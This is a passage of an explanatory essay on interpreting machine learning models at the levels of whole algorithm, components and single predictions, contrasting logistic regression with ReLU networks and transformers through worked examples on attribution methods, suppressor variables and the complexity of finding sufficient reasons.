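# Interpreting deep neural networks at three levels: the whole algorithm, its parts, and single inputs

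## The three levels and the two kinds of model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how well people can understand the models that computers learn from data. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers. It takes in a description of a case, such as a patient's record or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. A training procedure sets the numbers by trying the formula on examples with known answers and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. Because no person chose the numbers, it is unclear how well people can understand them.

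How easily a model can be understood depends on the kind of model and on what one wants to understand. A regulator may want to know everything a model could do, while a patient may only want to know why she got her score. Deep neural networks, the models behind nearly all current AI, are hard to understand in either way. The usual comparison is logistic regression, a far simpler method that lenders and medical researchers use and most people in the field consider easy to understand.

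### Logistic regression and deep networks

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input feature (a number that describes the case, such as age) by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, the intercept, and then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With input features $x_1$ to $x_n$, weights $\beta_1$ to $\beta_n$ and intercept $\beta_0$, the probability is

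$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n))}$$

A little algebra gives the form that people actually interpret:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, or how many times as likely the outcome is to happen as not. Its logarithm is the log-odds, which logistic regression computes by adding up a contribution from each input and a constant. This is the main reason people consider the model easy to interpret.

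Christoph Molnar, who wrote the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, fits such a model to predict cervical cancer from a woman's risk factors. It has five inputs, so it holds six numbers:

log-odds = −2.91 − 0.12 × contraceptives + 0.26 × smokes + 0.04 × pregnancies + 0.82 × STDs + 0.62 × IUD

That one line is the entire model, and it has five inputs. Hormonal contraceptives, smoking and an intrauterine device (IUD) each count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The other two inputs are the number of pregnancies and the number of diagnosed sexually transmitted diseases.

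A deep neural network repeats the same ingredient many times over. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant, and puts the result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The neurons sit in layers. Those in the first layer work on the input features, those in the next layer work on the first layer's outputs, and so on up to an output neuron that delivers the prediction. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), a network for a yes-or-no outcome computes

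$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h_1+b_2),\quad p=\mathrm{logistic}(w\cdot h_2+b)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $w$ is a list of them, the $b$'s are the constants, and "logistic" is the squeezing function from before. Take away the hidden layers and what remains is exactly logistic regression. Taking away only the ReLUs has the same effect, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. So the whole difference between the two kinds of model lies in the layers and the non-linear step between them.

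First, the two kinds of model differ greatly in size. A network with the cancer model's five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each is tiny by present standards, but it holds 10,801 numbers, compared with the cancer model's six. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes an openly downloadable language model from July 2026 with 2.8 trillion numbers. Reading one of them every second, day and night, would take about 89,000 years.

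### Three things one might understand

Understanding a model at the whole-algorithm level means understanding the computation it performs on every possible input. "Algorithm" here means the trained model, including its weights, not the training procedure. The cancer model can almost be understood this way. Someone who has read its six numbers can draw conclusions about the scores of patients nobody has examined yet. For instance, a woman with no pregnancies and no diagnosed infections cannot score above about 12 percent, whatever her other answers. The reader also knows that the inputs don't interact on the log-odds scale, because the formula has no interaction terms.

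The part level concerns what each component does. In logistic regression the components are the weights. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of Molnar's book, explains that when an input rises by one unit and the others stay the same, the odds change by a factor of $\exp(\beta)$. Given the weight of 0.82 on diagnosed infections, each additional infection therefore multiplies the odds by 2.27 for every patient. But the effect on the *probability* varies between patients, since the same factor raises a probability of 5 percent to about 11 percent and one of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

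Readers of single weights can also mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. The weight on smoking is 0.26, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.37. We therefore know exactly what this model does with the answer "smokes", but the data give little evidence about whether the weight should be positive.

At the single-input level, the aim is only to understand the part of the computation that produced the output for one case. For a smoker with two pregnancies and one diagnosed infection, the complete explanation is that the model adds three small amounts to −2.91 and converts the sum to a probability of about 15 percent.

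The small network with the same five inputs has 10,801 numbers, too many for anyone to survey. A single weight in its first layer feeds one neuron, whose output feeds all 100 neurons of the next layer. On inputs where that first neuron's sum is negative, the weight has no effect on the prediction. The weight therefore has no fixed meaning such as "multiplies the odds by 2.27". A computer can print every intermediate result for one case, but the printout would contain some ten thousand multiplications. Molnar writes in *Methods Overview* that one prediction in a larger network can take millions, and that people have no chance of following the exact route from input to output.

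### How Lipton, Molnar and Creel divide the subject

Authors divide the subject differently, and the same word can mean different things in two papers. Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper in which Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency of the entire model, of its individual components, and of the training algorithm. Molnar's *Methods Overview* instead classifies models by whether they can be understood entirely, in parts, or in their predictions. The philosopher Kathleen Creel came to the subject from scientific computing, where climate simulations can be opaque as well as neural networks. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2019) separates the algorithm, the way code implements it, and the way that code runs on particular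 hardware and data.

| Level | Lipton | Molnar | Creel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole algorithm | simulatability | the entire model | functional transparency |
| Part | decomposability | parts of the model | structural transparency, roughly |
| Single input | no separate level | the predictions | run transparency, roughly |
| Training procedure | algorithmic transparency | a separate scope in an earlier edition | also under functional transparency |

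The training procedure is the easiest place to get confused. Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" refers only to how a model learns. He points out that one can prove training will converge to a unique solution for linear models, but that there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Molnar notes an exception in logistic regression, where the weight of an input that perfectly separates the two outcomes grows without limit, so training never converges. Creel remarks in a footnote that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the learning produces, and she lets functional transparency cover both. Someone can understand either without the other. For example, a student can write down the rule that trains a network without knowing what the trained network does with a photograph. An earlier edition of Molnar's chapter, *Scope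 of Interpretability*, makes the same separation and adds a scope for groups of predictions, which one can treat as a small dataset or as individual cases.

It is less clear where single predictions fit. Lipton has no transparency level for them. He discusses local explanations, which describe what a network depends on near one input, as a form of post-hoc interpretation. Post-hoc interpretations give information about a trained model but may not reveal how it works. Yet his test for understanding the entire model is whether a person could take the input data and the parameters and carry out every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Read literally, this test applies to one input. Creel noticed the ambiguity and suggested that Lipton may have meant every possible input.

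Creel's scheme fits the three levels only loosely, because she had computer programs in mind. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the written code produces its result, including how its parts work together. Run transparency also covers physical events. In one of her examples, cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment of a telescope on a high-altitude balloon and corrupt the data, an error that studying the algorithm would not reveal. For explaining why a network gave a certain output, the useful part of her idea is just that a particular run on particular data can be studied in its own right. She also argues that the three kinds of transparency are independent, so having one never guarantees another. That seems right for trained networks, and it is a good reason to ask about each level separately rather than ask whether a model is "interpretable".

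### The size of a model and the work for one input

Lipton saw that simulatability places demands on both the size of a model and the amount of computation a single prediction takes. In logistic regression these demands amount to the same thing, because every prediction uses every weight. The same is true of an ordinary network, where every layer processes every input.

A large decision tree is opaque as a whole but quite transparent on any single input. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, each of which might be as simple as whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A case starts at the root, each answer determines the next question, and the case ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. A tree that is twenty questions deep, with every branch full, has more than a million leaves and about as many questions, which is too many for anyone to take in. But each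 case meets only twenty of those questions, and Molnar writes in his overview that the list of decisions that led to a prediction explains that prediction.

Creel objects to calling the tree transparent on these grounds. If following one path were enough, any program with a single simple route through it would count as transparent. Her example is the route that immediately produces an error message. Transparency of the whole would then depend on "the luck of the simplest path". She accepts that it is reasonable to separate individual predictions from the whole model, and insists only that one cannot stand in for the other. She thinks following every path in turn would not help much either, since there are infinitely many possible inputs. One needs to know how the components relate to each other.

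Her remarks on neural networks also apply to the single-input level. She writes that someone with the weights and an image could trace the responses of all the thousands of neurons and predict how the network will classify the image. It would still be unclear why the network got that image right and how much each neuron contributed. The record of neuron responses is complete, but its individual steps mean nothing to the reader, unlike the twenty questions in the tree. A short path is useful only if its steps are readable, and a network doesn't automatically provide either.

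The forum post *Operationalizing Interpretability* offers nearest-neighbour classification as another case where size is misleading. This method stores its whole dataset, perhaps millions of examples, and classifies a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones. The post suggests that a person could feasibly carry it out. That is doubtful by hand, since the person would have to compare the new case with every stored example. But the explanation is short, because it only has to show the five most similar patients and say that four of them had the disease. The amount of calculation is evidently also separate from the length of a satisfying explanation.

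Some of the largest current networks also use only a fraction of their numbers at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which holds 47 billion numbers and uses 13 billion of them on any one token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, which amounts to 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion numbers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At one number a second, the imaginary reader would need about 3,300 years to read the numbers used for one token, compared with 89,000 years for all of them.

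### Whether logistic regression deserves its reputation

In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 essay on the site KDnuggets, Lipton disputed the common belief that logistic regression is interpretable and neural networks are black boxes, which make predictions in ways nobody can reason about. As a rough measure of how widespread the belief was, he searched Google for "neural network black box" and got 2.41 million results. "Logistic regression black box" gave 600,000, and most of those pages mentioned logistic regression only as the interpretable alternative. The belief also matters in practice. According to Lipton's 2016 paper, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and has named interpretability as a reason.

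His reply starts with the example of a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from a million inputs, a scale not far from what happens in genomics. A program could still pick out the largest contributions to a patient's score and turn them into a sentence about sugar intake and body mass. But if the evidence is spread thinly over all the inputs, a sentence about the top three would misdescribe what the model did. Lipton concludes in the later paper that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a big enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Molnar is stricter. He doubts anyone can picture even a linear model with five inputs, and would call a model entirely interpretable, "if at all", only when it is very sparse or very short.

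To compete with networks, linear models often need inputs that engineers have heavily processed, for example by compressing thousands of measurements into a few composite scores. It is then hard to say what the weight on such a score means, even though the weight itself is easy to read. Networks are harder to understand, but their inputs are usually easier to understand because they tend to be raw or lightly processed data. Lipton cites his own work with David Kale and Randall Wetzel on clinical time series, where linear models could approach a network's accuracy only by giving up inputs with a plain meaning.

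Even when the inputs are easy to understand, the meaning of a weight depends on which other inputs the model has. In the diabetes model, sugar intake should intuitively get a positive weight, but if the model also has a measurement of blood glucose, which predicts the disease far better, the weight will shift to that measurement. The link between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Molnar gives the example of a house-price model with a negative weight on the number of rooms. The model already accounts for floor area, and among flats of equal size, buyers may prefer fewer, bigger rooms. Each weight is easy to read, but it only describes how the prediction changes when all the other inputs stay fixed, which they seldom do in real life.

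Lipton's argument works well against the idea that a *kind* of model is readable regardless of its size and inputs, but it does less to show that linear models and deep networks are equally readable in practice. He compares a huge linear model with a compact network, and the networks that people most want to understand are no longer compact. Kimi K3 has 2.8 million times as many parameters as a logistic regression with a million inputs. Lipton also grants that looking at individual parameters yields no simple explanation of a deep network, so networks may well be harder to understand when there are few inputs.

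One advantage of the linear model does not depend on its size. In both kinds of model, we can calculate how much the output would change if one feature increased slightly. In logistic regression, the change in log-odds per unit of the feature is the feature's weight. This holds for every case and for changes of any size, even in a model with a million features. In a deep network, the result applies only to the case for which it was calculated. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel of an image may produce a very different map of which pixels matter.

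## One prediction worked through by hand in logistic regression and in a small neural network

Models small enough to calculate by hand show why a finding about one input holds for every case in a linear model but often not in a neural network.

### A patient's risk as a sum

Suppose a logistic regression estimates a patient's risk of diabetes from sugar intake, body mass index (BMI) and exercise, each scored from 0 to 5. The three inputs come from Lipton's essay on KDnuggets, and the weights are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy:

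log-odds = −3 + 0.8 × sugar + 1.2 × BMI − 0.5 × exercise

One patient scores 2 for sugar, 2 for BMI and 1 for exercise. Sugar contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, BMI contributes 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and exercise contributes −0.5. Adding the intercept of −3 gives 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 62 percent. As with the cancer model, this sum fully explains the prediction.

One more unit of sugar adds 0.8 to the log-odds of every patient, but the effect on the probability varies, as it did in the cancer model:

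| Patient (sugar, BMI, exercise) | Log-odds before and after | Probability before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −3.0 → −2.2 | 4.7% → 10.0% | 5.2 points |
| (2, 2, 1) | 0.5 → 1.3 | 62.2% → 78.6% | 16.3 points |
| (4, 4, 2) | 4.0 → 4.8 | 98.2% → 99.2% | 1.0 point |

The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* compares changes on the log-odds scale when the starting probabilities differ. By contrast, *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory*, which models whether players correctly answer questions about figures from their own country, reports average changes in probability next to the coefficients because log-odds are hard to interpret. For the three patients above, the average change is 7.5 points, but none of them has a change of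 that size.

The contributions don't add up neatly in percentages either. The intercept alone gives a probability of 4.7 percent. Adding this patient's sugar raises it by 15 points, but if her BMI is added first, her sugar raises it by 38 points. So even in logistic regression, a feature's contribution is independent of the order only on the log-odds scale.

Each contribution is also relative to a baseline. The 1.6 for sugar is relative to someone who scores 0. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the popular explanation method SHAP, uses the average as the baseline. In a linear model with independent inputs, each contribution is then the weight times the input's distance from its mean. Suppose the average patient scores 1 for sugar, 2 for BMI and 2 for exercise, which gives log-odds of −0.8. Our patient then gets 0.8 for sugar, 0 for BMI and +0.5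 for exercise, since she exercises less than average. BMI had the largest contribution with the zero baseline and has none with the average baseline, but adding either set of contributions to the log-odds of its baseline gives 0.5.

With a baseline of zero, an input's contribution depends on how the data are coded. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), being male contributes nothing to a linear model's prediction under one coding of gender and −10 under another. Measuring from the average removes the discrepancy. It also addresses Lipton's concern that a large weight may explain few decisions if the input has the same value in 95 percent of cases, because such an input then contributes almost nothing to most predictions.

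### A network with two hidden neurons

The following network has two inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-1$$

We can think of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the readings of two thermometers in the same room, and of the score as the log-odds that one of them is broken.

At (3, 1) the first neuron computes 2 and the second computes ReLU(−2), which is 0. The score therefore reduces to $x_1-x_2-1$, which equals 1, or a probability of 73 percent. This prediction is as easy to explain as one from the diabetes model. At (1, 3) the score is again 1, but now the first neuron is off and the formula is $x_2-x_1-1$. The weight of $x_1$ has changed from 1 to −1, so it depends on the input.

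Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 6 moves the input from (3, 1) to (3, 6). The formula that was exact at (3, 1) now gives a score of 3 − 6 − 1 = −4, a probability below 2 percent. But once $x_2$ passes 3, the active neuron turns off and the other turns on, so the network's true score is 2, a probability of 88 percent. The local formula gets both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

A logistic regression on these two inputs could not do the same job with any choice of weights. The point (2, 2) lies halfway between (3, 1) and (1, 3), so a linear score that equals 1 at both of those points also equals 1 at (2, 2). The network's score there is −1, which is correct because the thermometers agree.

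Yet the network as a whole just computes the gap between the two readings and subtracts 1. Anyone who knows this can predict every output, so it is a better explanation than either local formula. This whole-algorithm explanation is also shorter than a collection of single-input explanations. But we have it only because a person chose the weights with thermometers in mind. With a trained network, someone has to discover the description, and there may not be a short one.

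Explanations of single predictions often assume that a complicated model behaves simply near any one case. *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of a 100-square-metre flat. Its predicted price may change linearly as its size varies by up to 10 square metres, even though price and size are not linearly related across the whole market. A ReLU network is exactly linear near a given input, but the linear region can be very small.

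### One formula for each activation pattern

What happened with the thermometers happens in every ReLU network. A neuron that is on passes its number along unchanged, and a neuron that is off multiplies it by zero. Both operations are linear, so once we know the activation pattern, everything that remains is linear too. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the formula for any number of layers. With two hidden layers, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be tables that have a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. Then

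$$\text{log-odds} = (w D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1)\,x + (w D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + w D_2 b_2 + b)$$

The first bracket is a list of weights, one per input, and the second is an intercept. Together they define an ordinary logistic regression, which a computer can work out with a few multiplications. It matches the network exactly on every input with this activation pattern. Those inputs form a region with flat sides, because each neuron adds the condition that a weighted sum is above or below zero. The region is also convex, so if two patients share an activation pattern, any patient on the straight line between them shares it too.

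A network with $n$ neurons that can each be on or off has at most $2^n$ patterns. The thermometer network could have four, but its neurons are never both on, and both are off only when the readings are equal. That leaves two proper regions. Sudjianto and colleagues draw the regions of a slightly larger toy network with two inputs and six hidden neurons, where only 22 of the 64 possible patterns occur.

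Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimated how many patterns to expect in practice. They found that when the neurons outnumber the inputs, the typical number is roughly $N^d/d!$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $d$ the number of inputs, regardless of the number of layers. They proved an upper bound of this form for networks with random weights, under some conditions on the weights and constants, and argued that it should roughly hold after training. They tested this by training networks on images of handwritten digits and counting the regions on two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images. The count began near $N^2/2$ and changed little over 20 passes through the data.

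For a network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, $2^{200}$ has 61 digits, while Hanin and Rolnick's estimate is about 2.7 billion. That is far smaller, but still too large to be useful to a human reader. The estimate is even less helpful for images, because its exponent is the number of inputs, and a picture has thousands.

One option is to list only the regions that contain real cases. Sudjianto and colleagues did this with 9,871 credit records from FICO, each with 35 inputs. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons each on 80 percent of the records, or roughly 7,900. These fell into 7,423 regions, so there was nearly one formula per record. 98.2 percent of the regions contained either a single record or only records with the same outcome.

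Each of these formulas has 36 numbers, and the full list has about 267,000. The network itself has 6,401, so rewriting it as a collection of readable models made it about 40 times longer. Sudjianto and colleagues also trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric circles, a task a person could describe in one sentence, and that network split into 530 formulas. They conclude that their local interpretations apply only to regions with enough cases, and they merge the small regions with their neighbours. *REALM* (2026) similarly groups the exact regions into a few larger ones where the network is approximately linear. The merged formulas are easier to read but no longer exact.

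### When either input would have been enough

Inside its region, a ReLU network has an exact linear formula, but that formula can still be a poor explanation of the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a network of one hidden neuron:

$$\text{output} = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$$

An alarm is connected to two smoke detectors, each of which sends it a 1 for smoke and a 0 otherwise. The alarm's output is 1 if either or both inputs are 1, and 0 if both are 0.

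At (1, 1) the hidden neuron is off, and the local formula is "output = 1", with a weight of zero on each input. The gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input, is therefore zero. Removing one input, by setting it to 0, also leaves the output at 1, because the other detector keeps the alarm on. By either test, neither detector contributed to the alarm, but removing both drops the output from 1 to 0.

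Shapley values give a different answer. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To compute them, we start from the baseline (0, 0), switch the inputs to their real values one at a time, and record how much the output rises at each step. We repeat this for every possible order and average each input's results. Whichever detector is switched first gets the full credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders.

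This may look like the sensible answer, but it also loses information. Consider an alarm that goes off only if both detectors find smoke, such as ReLU($x_1+x_2-1$), again at (1, 1):

| | Either detector is enough | Both detectors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each input | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output if one input is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output if both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

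The Shapley values are the same for two alarms that work quite differently. Taking the gradient and removing single inputs both distinguish the alarms, but they assign no credit to any input of the alarm that one detector is enough to trigger.

None of this trouble arises in the diabetes model on the log-odds scale. Setting the patient's sugar to 0 lowers her log-odds by 1.6, whether or not we have already removed her BMI. Every order therefore gives the same result, and the Shapley value is also 1.6. Multiplying the gradient for sugar, 0.8, by her distance from the baseline gives 1.6 as well.

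Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each input's contribution to the output, while the gradient alone gives the effect of a small change. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments whose final capital is $1.05x_1+10x_2$. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second gets 105,000 dollars from the first and 10,000 from the second. But the next dollar should go into the second, where it returns 10 dollars instead of 1.05.

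The agreement also depends on removing inputs in the same way. Some versions of Shapley values replace a removed input with values that are likely given the other inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows that when inputs are correlated, this can give an input with zero weight as much credit as one that the linear model uses.

Ancona and colleagues explain why the answers differ in other models. Ideally, the scores of any group of inputs would add up to the change in output when that whole group is removed. For the alarm that needs only one detector, this would require scores of 0 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$ but a sum of 1, which is impossible. They proved that five common attribution methods meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and that all five then give the same scores. One score per input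 is too few numbers to record what the inputs do in combination, since even three inputs form seven groups.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey this family of methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They recommend that researchers publish the assumptions along with the scores. That is good advice, though it doesn't tell a user which assumptions to choose. For the smoke alarm, the most helpful explanation is that either detector was enough, rather than a list of scores. Each detector is a sufficient reason, which means a set of inputs that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Finding such reasons is easy here but can take a great deal of computation in large networks.

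Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each be sufficient. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that overdetermination also affects research on the internal parts of networks, which relies heavily on ablation (switching parts off). If two parts can each do the same job, switching off one has no visible effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no role.

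### What depth adds

We could describe the toy networks because each neuron computed something we could explain in terms of the inputs. The first neuron of the thermometer network, for example, computes how far the first reading exceeds the second. In a deep network, the next layer mixes a hundred such quantities, applies ReLU, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. After two or three rounds, we usually can't describe in everyday words what a neuron computes. The diabetes model has no such intermediate quantities, and each of its products involves one input that a doctor could look up.

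Explaining each step and then joining the explanations may not work either. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but nobody would say that the hiker survived thanks to the boulder. Similarly, an output can depend on neuron B, and neuron B on neuron A, without the output depending on neuron A. Mueller expects this to be common in networks, because many routes connect any two distant neurons and their effects can cancel out.

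Depth also brings interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. With two thermometers there was only one possible interaction. The 35 inputs of the FICO records form about 34 billion groups of two or more, and a network can let any of them interact. A single region's formula doesn't show these interactions, because the inputs simply add up within a region. They become visible only when the weights change from one region to the next. Sudjianto and colleagues read each region separately and left measuring interactions for later work.

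Lipton counted raw inputs as a point in favour of networks, but they are more of a handicap when explaining a single prediction. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. The regional formula for a ReLU network that classifies it has one weight for each number, and all the contributions are exact, but a statement like "the red value of pixel 40,000 added 0.002" explains little. People want to hear about ears and wheels, and if the network represents those at all, it does so in its unnamed intermediate quantities.

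### Why transformers lack even the regional formula

Most of today's language models are transformers, and the argument about activation patterns doesn't apply to them. It needs an operation that is linear once we know which neurons are on. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, goes through three operations in transformers that are not like this. Attention, which moves information between words, multiplies one quantity computed from the input by another, also computed from the input. Normalisation divides the activations by a measure of their own spread. And instead of ReLU, many models use smooth functions such as Swish, which multiplies a number by a fraction that depends on that same number:

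$$\mathrm{Swish}(x)=x\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The graph of this function is curved, so a straight line can't match it over any stretch, however short.

Golden still got a linear formula by running the model on a text, recording the value of each non-linear factor, and freezing those values as constants. Everything else is linear. For Swish at $x=2$, the fraction is 0.88, so the frozen formula is $0.88x$, which gives the correct output of 1.76. Golden did this for entire language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the frozen formulas reproduced their outputs with a relative error of around one in a million at standard precision.

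But the formula is valid only at that one input. At $x=-2$ the frozen formula gives −1.76, while the true value is −0.24. It also gives the wrong effect for small changes around $x=2$, where Swish rises at a rate of 1.09 and the frozen formula at 0.88. A regional formula in a ReLU network gives the right effect for a small change. Golden acknowledges that the frozen formula becomes extremely different a short distance away, but considers this less of a problem for language models, whose inputs are separate words with nothing in between. That is a fair point about small changes, but predicting what would happen if one word were different still requires a new formula.

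The accuracy in itself is also not very informative. A linear formula can match any function at a single non-zero input, for instance by using the output divided by the input as a weight. The value of Golden's formulas depends on whether people can learn from them, and they are enormous. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, each token has a table of more than nine million numbers. Golden therefore extracts the dominant directions from each table and looks up the closest words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", these included "bridge", "highway" and "exit". This suggests the tables contain something meaningful, but the summary is no longer the exact calculation.

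### A true explanation that misleads

Logistic regression's formula describes the model's own arithmetic well. But people usually also want to learn something about patients or borrowers from an explanation, and even an exact linear formula can fail badly at that.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two inputs. A signal is 1 for sick people and −1 for healthy ones. The first input is the signal plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone:

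$$x_1=\text{signal}+\text{noise},\qquad x_2=\text{noise}$$

The second input, $x_2$, is unrelated to the disease, so a model that used only $x_2$ would do no better than a coin toss. Yet the best linear model is $x_1 - x_2$, because subtracting $x_2$ removes the noise and recovers the signal perfectly. For a sick person with noise of 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, which contribute 4 and −3 to a score of 1. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude from the −3 that a high value of $x_2$ is a sign of health.

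Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by cancelling something irrelevant in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model has to correct for age, so it gives age a weight. If blood pressure rises with age, that weight will be negative, and aging will appear to protect people from the disease.

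In the more general version that Wilming and colleagues analyse, the noise in the two inputs is only correlated, but the weight on the suppressor can still be large. With a correlation of 0.8 and the noise variances they use in their plots (0.8 and 0.5), it is about as large as the weight on the input that contains the signal. Testing the model by removing inputs doesn't expose the problem, because removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse. Most of the explanation methods they examined give the suppressor some importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the same issue in common methods for explaining more complicated models, so networks have this problem as well as others that linear models don't have.

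If we have the data, we can spot the suppressor by calculating how strongly each input correlates with the model's output. In the example with two inputs, the output is the signal, which is unrelated to the noise, so $x_2$ gets a score of zero. But the correlation doesn't measure how changing an input affects the prediction. If a clerk mistypes a patient's age, we need the weight to calculate how far off the prediction will be.

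Haufe and colleagues conclude that even simple models have no unambiguous interpretation without knowledge of how the data came about. Their example, which matters to regulators, is a hiring model with a weight on sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another input, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. I would still call logistic regression transparent because its arithmetic is clear, but people can understand every step of a prediction and draw the wrong conclusion about the world.

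### How much of the clarity comes from names

In the forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that much of the apparent clarity of traditional models comes from the names people give their variables. His example is a causal diagram in which the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. If the names were replaced with random strings, the model would work exactly as before, but nobody could tell what it was about. Wentworth defines interpretability as matching a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and he sees no better way of doing this for a node labelled "tree" than for an unlabelled neuron.

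We can also replace the variable names in the diabetes model with letters. The result, −3 + 0.8a + 1.2b − 0.5c, is still easy to calculate, but we learn nothing about diabetes from it. The suppressor example also supports Wentworth, because the label "age" is accurate there but still misleads the reader about what the variable does in the model.

A commenter on the post objected that its title goes too far, because a model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000. With a trillion parameters against a quadrillion, neither model is interpretable, so the difference in size doesn't matter. That seems right, and logistic regression has a further advantage because its labels are attached to inputs that somebody measured, such as a patient's sugar intake. The label may be inaccurate, but its connection to the world doesn't depend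 on the model. A network's inputs have labels of this kind too, but its hidden neurons don't, and neither does a node in a causal diagram that stands for something nobody measured.

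## What complexity theory proves about the cost of explaining a prediction

Even when every input feature has a clear name, someone still has to find the explanation. Using complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, researchers can prove that this search is harder for networks than for linear models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. For a precise question about a prediction, they call one kind of model more interpretable than another if a computer can answer the question with fundamentally less work.

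Their example is a journal whose editors let a model accept or reject papers. A rejected author could ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for the share of similar papers that the model accepts. An editor could also reply that the paper is over 10 pages long with a font smaller than 11 points, and that the model rejects all such papers whatever else they contain. This last answer is a sufficient reason, just as each smoke detector was in the earlier example of an alarm that needs only one.

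In most of these proofs, every input and output is 0 or 1. The linear model is then a perceptron, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold. Logistic regression is also a perceptron when a cutoff turns its probability into a decision, such as approving every applicant whose predicted probability is at least 50 percent.

### Why ranking the features works for a linear model

Take a perceptron that outputs 1 if

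$$5x_1+3x_2+2x_3+x_4\ge 6$$

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1) the total is 9, so the output is 1. No single feature is a sufficient reason. Even if we hold $x_1$ at 1, the total can drop to 5 when the other features are all 0. But holding $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees a total of at least 8, and holding $x_1$ and $x_4$ guarantees at least 6. So the smallest sufficient reasons are {$x_1$, $x_2$} and {$x_1$, $x_4$}.

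We could find them by testing all 16 sets of features, but with 100 features there are about $10^{30}$ sets. For a linear model, it is faster to calculate how much fixing each feature at its current value raises the lowest possible total. The increase is 5 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$, 1 for $x_4$, and 0 for $x_3$, which is already at its worst value. We then fix features in order from the largest increase to the smallest until the guaranteed total reaches 6, which happens after $x_1$ and $x_2$.

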